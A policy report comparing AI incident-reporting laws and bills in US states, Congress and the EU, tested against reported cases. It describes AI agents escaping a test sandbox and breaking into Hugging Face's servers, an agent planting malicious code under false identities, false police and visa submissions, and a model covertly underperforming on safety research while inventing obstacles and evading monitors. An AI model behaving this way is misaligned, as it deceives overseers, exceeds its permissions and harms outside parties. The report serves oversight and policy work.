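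The exclusion keeps agents that outsiders have hijacked separate from agents that depart from their task on their own. This helps researchers because the two problems need different remedies. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for potential victims. An organisation whose records have leaked suffers the same loss either way, and often cannot tell whether the agent was hijacked. The exclusion does limited practical damage, since the guidance includes a separate instruction for operators to meet their existing duties to report cybersecurity incidents. But a developer may also need weeks to establish whether an attacker was involved, and a count of control incidents will be incomplete until then.

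The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition, which does not require deception, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI told its agents to attack test targets, not a real company, and their actions defeated the sandbox. But the guidance creates no new duty to report. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten practices as voluntary.

### Three bills in the House of Representatives

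Three proposed federal laws would make reporting compulsory, each with a different definition.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, keeps the states' four categories but removes the requirement for death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, would be reportable. The deception category stays almost the same and still requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

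With the injury requirement removed, what counts as reportable depends far more on the phrase "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, repeats the phrase without explaining it. The phrase could cover only cases where a developer can no longer stop or correct a model, or it could cover any case where a model gets outside the limits set for it, which would make every escape from a sandbox reportable.

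The Hugging Face breach is reportable on the broad reading but doubtful on the narrow one, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down, although it did not finish doing so until July 29. Rep. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, called the breach the kind of incident that should not stay hidden, in a statement quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. Her statement shows what at least one supporter hopes the bill will do, but it cannot settle what the bill's words mean. The rulemaking powers in section 3 do not expressly include defining them.

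The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, has the widest scope. It would require reports of seven kinds of activity:

- behaviour in which a model appears to be trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out
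- capabilities that could materially assist cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research, where the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for security
- capabilities that could materially help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses that would have posed a serious risk, and that only luck or someone outside the developer prevented
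- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation

Several of these are discoveries about a model, so a developer might have to report a test result even if the model had never left its sandbox. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers, giving particular weight to whether a model could engage in the listed activities. The bill sets no fixed amount of computation above which a model is covered.

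The first item on the list has a narrow exception for behaviour during tests. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. A developer that tempted an unreleased model to lie in an artificial scenario might meet all three conditions. OpenAI would struggle to meet them for the Hugging Face breach, because ExploitGym was designed to get agents to hack, but not to break out and attack a real company.

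The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9917, mainly concerns the ability to shut down AI systems, but it also requires reports of "covered incidents". These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system altering its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

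This definition is broad enough to include a system that pursued an unintended goal without doing any damage. But it covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The bill does not define "other structured testing", but ExploitGym seems to be a clear example of it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies this problem and also notes that the bill applies to systems a company offers to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Both points can be disputed, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and the test arguably ended, or at least its environment stopped being controlled, once the agents reached the internet. But the bill contains no rule for a test that reaches outside systems, so a developer would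 have good grounds for not reporting one.

The timing explains part of this mismatch. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The sponsors, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on July 23 and cited the breach as an example of the danger. The exclusion remained, so the bill may not require a report of that breach.

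Some exception for testing is reasonable, because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, sometimes thousands of times a day, and reports of every provoked lie would make the important ones hard to find. The state laws and the AI Incident Reporting Act exempt only behaviour that the evaluation was meant to produce. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts whatever happens during a test, including things the testers never intended. Developers often test their most capable models with reduced safeguards, so this exemption excludes one of the most likely settings for a serious incident.

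### Four cases under six definitions

The table shows how each definition would apply to four cases if every law were in force, the bills passed as introduced, and the developers and models were large enough to qualify. In the third case, which is hypothetical, an outside attacker copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody has yet suffered further harm.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Theft of weights without injury | Covert underperformance on safety research |
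|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Uncertain, probably no | No | No | Uncertain |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes for signatories of the Code; uncertain for others | Probably no |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Yes | Uncertain | No | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act | Uncertain, probably yes | Uncertain, probably no | Yes | Uncertain |
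| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably yes | Uncertain | Yes | Probably yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Uncertain, probably no | Probably no | No | Uncertain |

The state laws do not apply to Claude's 20 visa applications. The false information in them went to the State Department, not to Anthropic, and there is no sign that Claude deceived its developer or increased catastrophic risk. A serious harm under EU law is hard to find because the applications were incomplete and officials processed none of them. Whether the federal guidance applies is less clear. It lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, and applying to a real government for a visa is communication with an outsider. But Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests, and it has not published enough about the instructions to show whether Claude exceeded them. Without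 those details, it is also unclear whether the AI Incident Reporting Act applies, since filling in a public form does not necessarily involve getting round a safeguard.

The laws differ most on the theft of weights. It is reportable under the EU's Code and two of the federal bills, but not under any of the state laws. The federal guidance does not cover theft by a human because it concerns uninstructed actions by AI agents. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover it either, because it mentions access to weights only where a system obtains its own. Both could apply if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, although the Kill Switch Act would still exclude a copy made during a structured test.

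The last case involves no outside victim. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

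This is a stronger case of deception under state law than the Hugging Face breach, because a model that invents an obstacle gives its developer false information. It is less clear that the model was trying to subvert controls or monitoring, since poor work can go undetected without being intended to evade monitoring, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The matched tasks might fall under the exception for evaluations, but what staff saw in ordinary work would not. A model that quietly weakens safety research could plausibly add to catastrophic risk by making every later model more dangerous, but the statute does not specify whether such indirect effects count.

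The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably cover the case, since it requires only behaviour that suggests an attempt to deceive operators or otherwise undermine reliable human control. The AI Kill Switch Act might also cover it, as concealment from a monitoring mechanism or pursuit of an unintended goal, if the behaviour occurred outside structured testing. The federal guidance is harder to apply because its definition refers to "actions", and the model's main fault was doing less than it could. The agencies would have to decide whether deliberately withholding effort counts as an action.

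## Whether near misses and dangerous capabilities should be reported

Most reporting rules now in force apply only after someone has suffered harm. Critics want authorities to hear about near misses too, and about discoveries that a model can do something dangerous, even if it never has.

### The argument for reporting before harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into stages. For example, an unguarded route from a sandbox to the internet is a hazard. When a developer runs an agent in that sandbox, the hazard becomes a situation. The result is a near miss if the agent takes the route but damages nothing outside, and a harm event if it breaks into another company's servers.

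The argument for reporting near misses has three premises:

- Severe events are rare, so an authority that hears only about them has little to learn from.
- Severe events often have the same causes as near misses, which are much more common.
- An authority usually hears about severe harm anyway, when it is too late to prevent it.

Medical figures support the claim that major harm is rare. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. The ratio for AI could be quite different, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took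 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for products on sale.

The claim about shared causes matters most, because a near miss is a useful warning only if the same fault could later do damage. In one of the British test runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but a less careful one might not have. After a wrongly connected test environment allowed the break-ins, Anthropic checked its other recent evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various other sandbox misconfigurations, although they did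 not compromise an outside system in any of these cases.

OpenAI's missed warnings show how an early report might have helped. Around May 26, staff noticed messages in the company's package software. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If that deadline had also applied to near misses, a report on the messages would have been due around June 10, four weeks before OpenAI's agents used the software to reach the internet and went on to attack Hugging Face. A report on the more alarming takeover of July 5 would have been due on July 20, a week after the breach ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had recognized that the messages were important, which OpenAI's own incident leaders failed to do.

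The premise that governments already know about severe harm is true of deaths and blackouts but much less true of break-ins. Australia's government did not know about the Medicare breach for 83 days. This suggests that laws should require reports of less severe harm, whether or not they cover near misses.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

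GovAI also wants the duty to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would close the gaps in EU law for unreleased research models and in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act for structured tests. Maheshwari and colleagues define internal use to include released models that staff run with extra capabilities or fewer safety filters, so a company could not exempt a model from the rule by selling a restricted version of it.

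### The case for voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary channels for near misses, warns that broad triggers for mandatory reporting may discourage companies from sharing early warnings. If an engineer wants to tell a competitor's security team about an agent's odd behaviour, and that behaviour might be legally reportable, the engineer's company will probably want its lawyers to review the message first, so it may arrive late or not at all.

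A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its old transcripts voluntarily, but a company that expects penalties for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting those who report. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that authorities should not punish people who report their own near misses, and GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which are rules that provide such protection. Even with these protections, a company could be embarrassed by what it reports.

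The record of voluntary reporting is mixed. Aviation's close-call scheme is the usual example of success, but when US railways copied it, only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement does not include xAI. The Forum expects vague mandatory rules to make reports inconsistent too.

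Companies can use the exceptions in narrow mandatory rules to avoid reporting. Some US states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

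Legislators could require reports of some near misses and leave the rest voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave reports of near misses voluntary. But that would treat the British agent's attempt to plant malicious code as minor because a volunteer happened to be careful.

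Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a more selective test for near misses. A near miss must have posed a serious risk, and only luck or someone outside the developer must have prevented the harm. A case like the British one would qualify if the code could have done serious damage, though companies would still argue about what counts as luck. The bill separately requires reports of models that attempt to evade human oversight, so a developer might have to report an attempted escape even if its own monitor had blocked it.

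Governments may act before it is clear whether voluntary reporting works. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, possibly including improper model behaviour, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The recommendation came from a review of the Medicare breach, whose privacy consequences the prime minister called minor.

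### How many reports an agency can read

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that too many reports could hide the serious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers run agents a million times a day and their monitors flag 0.01% of the runs as possible near misses. If developers report every flag, an agency receives 100 reports a day. With five analysts who each read two reports a day, the backlog would grow by 90 a day. The agency would need 50 analysts to keep up.

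Real searches can be far larger. Anthropic's wider review covered 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins beyond the four already known, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A filter that flagged 0.01% of those transcripts would still have produced about 48,000 flags.

The same five analysts could do much better if developers sorted events by how bad the outcome could have been:

| Potential severity | Events a day | What developers send | What analysts read each day |
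|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2 | A full report on each | Both reports |
| Moderate | 18 | A short report on each | A random sample of 7 |
| Minor | 80 | A weekly summary from each of five developers | One summary |

If a summary takes as long to read as a report, this fills the analysts' 10 places. Random sampling works well for faults that recur. If one fault causes two of the 18 moderate events each day, the chance that a sample of seven misses both is 11/18 × 10/17, or about 36%. The analysts therefore have a 64% chance of seeing the fault on any day, and about 95% within three days. The chance of seeing an event that happens only once is 7 in 18, or 39%, so sampling is unsuitable for anything that could be catastrophic the first time.

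Summaries can reveal patterns that no single report would show, but they must include the total number of runs. If flags rose from 100 to 150 a day while runs doubled to two million, the rate would have fallen from 0.01% to 0.0075%. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. Without such figures, a rise in reports could mean more danger, more use or more press attention. Charnock and colleagues favour a regular schedule for reports on internal use too, because the risks continue between product releases.

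The main weakness of this system is that developers decide which events are minor. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that agents probing the research network were no reason to stop a test, and the staff might well have classed the event as minor. Automated sorting can also fail. Anthropic used AI agents for its first search of 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a further set from tests that also had internet access. It found that set in August while gathering records for METR, and the transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in in January. An agency should therefore sometimes inspect the records behind events classed as minor.

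### Capabilities as reportable discoveries

A near miss happens at a particular time, and investigators can ask what caused it. A dangerous capability may exist for months before a test reveals it, even if nothing has gone wrong. The reports also serve different purposes, because an authority may want to investigate the developer after an incident, but when a dangerous capability is discovered, it mainly needs to warn the people who can defend against it.

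*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out a system for reporting dangerous capabilities, loosely based on the way security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Whoever discovers a capability informs a government coordinator, who passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for it. They have limited time to prepare, because training gets cheaper and less advanced models may later acquire the same capability. Many experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might report too much to avoid liability, or too little if they feared legal protections would not cover a particular report.

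On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had separately revealed mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that help keep the internet secure. Nobody had introduced these weaknesses by mistake or malice, since they had always existed. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use. The companies' statement mentions no escape, break-in or victim, so none of the incident definitions now in force would apply. Governments still needed to know, because replacing cryptography takes years, although neither Britain nor the companies saw an immediate threat. Britain's target for replacing it in its highest-priority services is 2031, while the two companies now plan to move their own systems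 to newer standards by mid-2027.

Governments learned from the weaknesses which algorithms to replace. They also learned that two rival companies' models had found such weaknesses, which suggested that other developers' models, including foreign ones, might soon do the same. A conventional report of a software flaw would have covered only the weaknesses.

The companies say they told the US government promptly, which is evidence that voluntary reporting can work for capabilities. Outsiders cannot check how promptly, because the companies are withholding the exact dates. The companies also had a strong interest in reporting, since their own systems needed replacing. A developer with a weaker interest, or with a product launch at risk, might wait. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report capabilities that could assist such attacks on important infrastructure,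 according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Reporting a capability can disadvantage the developer. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The agency may have had good reasons, but developers who expect such requests have an incentive to test less or report later.

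### Open-weight models and deployed agents

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that rules based on training computation miss much of the danger from agents, because an agent's risk also depends on how much it can do unsupervised, which tools it has and where it is used. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Developers usually cannot see such uses of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents.

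Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that computation thresholds may become outdated quickly, but they would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, because rules on how people use AI raise costs for users and discourage adoption. This objection applies more strongly to licences and technical standards than to a duty to report serious events. Regulating developers also leaves the problem of open-weight models unsolved, because even a large developer does not have the deployer's records.

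Victims are unlikely to fill this gap. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Someone harmed by an agent would probably complain to the business that supplied it, which might not pass the complaint on unless required to.

Some harms would not look like an incident to any single business. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. Each company's own records might show an algorithm working normally, so an authority would need information from several companies to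 see the problem.

Extending every duty to every deployer would overwhelm the analysts again. Matias and Zhang count hundreds of thousands of agent tools in use by early 2026. If 200,000 of them each led to one report a year, an agency would receive about 550 a day. Mandatory reporting by deployers would have to be limited to serious events involving agents with substantial autonomy or access. For lesser problems, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting channels inside each organisation, with routines for using near misses to improve tests and instructions.

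Deployers are less useful sources of capability reports because frontier developers and specialist evaluators will usually see a new capability first. But outsiders can also discover one by modifying an open model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the hypothetical example of improvements to an open-source biology tool that make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. A rule covering only frontier developers would not require anyone to report that discovery, so the coordinator would also need a channel for independent researchers.

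## Deadlines, contents and evidence

The deadline for reporting an AI incident could run from when the agent acts, when someone at the developer notices, or when the developer concludes that the event meets the legal definition. Months can pass before anyone notices, and the developer may then take weeks to reach a conclusion.

### When the clock starts

The three state laws set the reporting deadline by what the developer knows, because a deadline that ran from the agent's act would be harsh, though easy to apply. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. If the law had allowed 15 days from the act, the report would have been due on August 2, and Anthropic would have been in breach for 57 days without knowing it had anything to report. Basing the deadline on knowledge is fairer, but it gives a developer that searches less carefully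 a later deadline.

California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but the reporting section does not define that word. OpenAI had recorded its breach of the Australian Medicare portal by August 12 but was validating the facts until about September 10. If the breach had been reportable, the report would have been due by August 27 if recording the event counts as discovering it, or by about September 25 if discovery requires confirmed facts. A company could even argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers find that every element of the definition is present. They might never find that in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where one element is a material increase in catastrophic risk.

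New York's wording leaves less room for delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its stricter requirement that an incident had definitely taken place, but legislators negotiated the change.

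The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that went to committee on July 23, does the same, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). An earlier draft bill allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

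The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Rep. Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives three weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach, would give developers seven days to report, starting when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This seems to depend on what the developer actually believes, so a company that had the evidence but had not yet interpreted it could claim that the seven days had not begun.

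All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act give a company 24 hours to report once it "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois therefore have a clearer test of when the deadline starts for ordinary incidents than for the most urgent ones. Few companies would dispute the wording while lives were at risk, but an attorney general might later have to prove when the company discovered the danger.

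It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. A court might treat what OpenAI's on-call staff learned from the June 27 alert as the company's knowledge, even though its leaders had not grasped the importance of the warning signs. The question is harder when nobody reads an alert, or when only an outside testing company knows a fact.

Uncertainty about which incidents must be reported can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

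Other authorities have not set a number of days. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. It then put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to inform authorities "promptly" when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Such wording lets a regulator adapt to circumstances, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether three days would be too long.

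### The Philadelphia tip under seven clocks

The table is based on the assumptions that the false tip was reportable under every rule, that all three bills had passed, and that each reporting period began on September 28, when Anthropic found the tip. Kodama and Chen set out the EU Code of Practice's deadlines, which depend on the type of harm.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report on the tip due |
|---|---|---|
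| California | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | October 13 |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | October 1 |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | October 1 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | October 13, if treated as harm to fundamental rights |
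| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | October 1 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days; less for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | October 5 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | October 13 |

Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was within 15 days but too late for the shorter deadlines. But the state laws' ordinary deadlines apply to reports to government agencies, and their reporting sections do not require a developer to tell the victim. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act's reporting section and the AI Incident Reporting Act. Anthropic could have met a 72-hour deadline by reporting to a state agency on October 1 without telling the police.

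None of these reporting deadlines shortens the 72 days before discovery. Even if Anthropic had told the police 72 hours after discovering the tip, they would have heard 75 days after it was sent instead of 81. Faster detection would have helped much more. If a review of agent transcripts every 14 days had caught the tip, even a 15-day deadline would have led to a report within 29 days of the tip. Legislators who want earlier warnings therefore need to regulate how developers search for incidents as well as how quickly they report them.

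### What a report must contain

The reporting forms in California and New York must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. Illinois's form has the same four items, but the statute expressly requires only the first three in a developer's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would require the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary of Commerce could add requirements by regulation.

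A minimal report on the Hugging Face breach could therefore be very short. OpenAI could have given the dates as July 11 to 13 and stated that its agents had deceived it in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. It could have added one sentence saying that they had left a test environment and entered another company's servers, then marked the incident as internal use. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, list what such a report would leave unanswered, including:

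- how hard the sandbox was to escape, and whether OpenAI had secured it properly
- what prompts and incentives the agents had, which affects how likely the behaviour is elsewhere
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public models
- how OpenAI detected the breach, and how much time and effort it took to stop the agents
- whether similar incidents had given OpenAI earlier warning
- how quickly OpenAI told those affected
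- when OpenAI would resume testing, and with what new precautions

OpenAI later answered several of these questions voluntarily. Its technical report described the missed warnings in May and June, which the state forms do not have to cover. But Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer more information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

The state laws also do not require reports to include the date of discovery. If a developer reported on October 7 that an incident had occurred on July 18, the agency could not tell from the required contents whether the developer had found it the day before or two months earlier, and therefore whether it had met its deadline.

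The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report the date or approximate period of discovery. They would also have to describe the event, its implications for national security or public safety, and any known or suspected causes, including attackers, vulnerabilities and failed safeguards. Developers would have to include only what they know when they report. The EU Code is more demanding. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires a root cause analysis, the chain of events, patterns found through monitoring after release, and corrective measures taken or recommended.

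A developer is unlikely to know all of this within a few days, and staff who are writing a long report cannot spend that time containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with containment, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later. The EU Code already requires reports in stages. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

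The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require follow-up reports as important information emerged. Under laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to. Anthropic later revised its explanation of the break-ins it disclosed in July, but those laws would not have required it to correct a report based on its first account.

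### Records for a later investigation

To work out why an agent misbehaved, investigators need logs of the instructions it received, its reasoning and outputs, the commands it ran and the external network addresses it contacted. They also need the exact version of the model involved, because training keeps changing the model and the developer may overwrite intermediate versions. Finally, they need a record of the agent's environment, including the sandbox's network settings and software, the agent's permissions, and which safeguards were on.

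If the developer has kept the model and its environment, investigators can repeat the task. They may need many attempts, because a model's actions vary by chance. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 100 repeats have about a 37% chance of showing nothing wrong, and 300 repeats have about a 5% chance. Repeats can help investigators estimate how common a fault is, but they cannot replace the original log, especially if the agent was using a live website that has since changed.

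Developers must keep these records before they know which ones will matter. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential that companies document relevant information continuously, because by the time they learn of an incident, information about what led to it is often scattered, lost or overwritten. The records may also need to last for months. Anthropic found the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days.

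Kodama and Chen report that signatories of the EU Code must retain documentation for at least five years, though that documentation might not include raw transcripts of unflagged runs. The reporting sections of the three state laws do not require developers to preserve logs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce demand a developer's records but does not expressly require the developer to have kept them.

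GovAI recommends that policymakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. This could also limit the burden, since storing every transcript for years would be expensive and customers' conversations contain private information. A law might require developers to keep records from agents with internet access for longer than records of ordinary chats.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. An engineer who rebuilds a faulty sandbox may erase the traces of how an agent got out. Article 73 of the EU AI Act addresses this problem for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Frontier developers could follow a similar rule without leaving a dangerous agent running. They could cut off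 its access, copy the affected machines and then make repairs.

An agent may also be able to alter the logs. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's servers, and an intruder with that access can often edit or delete records stored on the same machine. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs, according to Hoefer. A developer can make its logs tamper-resistant by copying each entry to a separate system that its agents cannot reach.

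### Tracing an agent to its developer

Good logs are of little use if nobody knows whose logs to search. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it did not know whose model was responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and accounts on other services, so tracing their activity could lead to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Identifying the model does not always reveal who was running it. GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, so a victim who recognised it might suspect OpenAI or any of its customers. If the model has open weights, its developer may have no record of the run. An attacker can also mislead outsiders by imitating another model's typical behaviour or using a false name.

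Slow attribution also delays the deadline. California requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to" their own frontier models, so a developer that does not know its model was involved can argue that it has discovered nothing reportable. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not confirm the connection until July 20. If the breach had been reportable and the reporting period had started on July 20, a report would have been due on July 23 under a 72-hour rule and on August 4 under a 15-day rule.

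GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents. Developers could, for example, add a cryptographic signature to their agents' web requests, so that a website can check which company is responsible. The Philadelphia police could have learned from such a signature that their tip came from an AI agent. Signatures would be less useful against an agent that escapes its sandbox and acts through a stolen account, because its requests might no longer pass through the system that adds them.

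For those cases, developers would need a searchable record of every outside address their agents had contacted. A victim could then supply the time and target of an attack, and the developer could look for a match. OpenAI could have used such a record to check whether its own agents were responsible as soon as Hugging Face announced the breach, provided the record included traffic sent through the package software the agents had exploited.

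## Who reviews and investigates the reports

After a developer files an incident report, officials need to review it and decide how urgent it is. If the event is serious, someone must investigate by obtaining the developer's records and working out what happened. Someone must then tell other developers what went wrong so they can fix the same fault. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, other companies needed to know whether their own package software had the flaw that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each chosen a body to receive reports, but none guarantees an independent investigation.

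### California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires, receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially through an online portal on the page of the office's cybersecurity centre, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Urgent reports due within 24 hours may go first to another appropriate authority, which the State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as law enforcement.

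SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the report's authors now works at Cal OES.

The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

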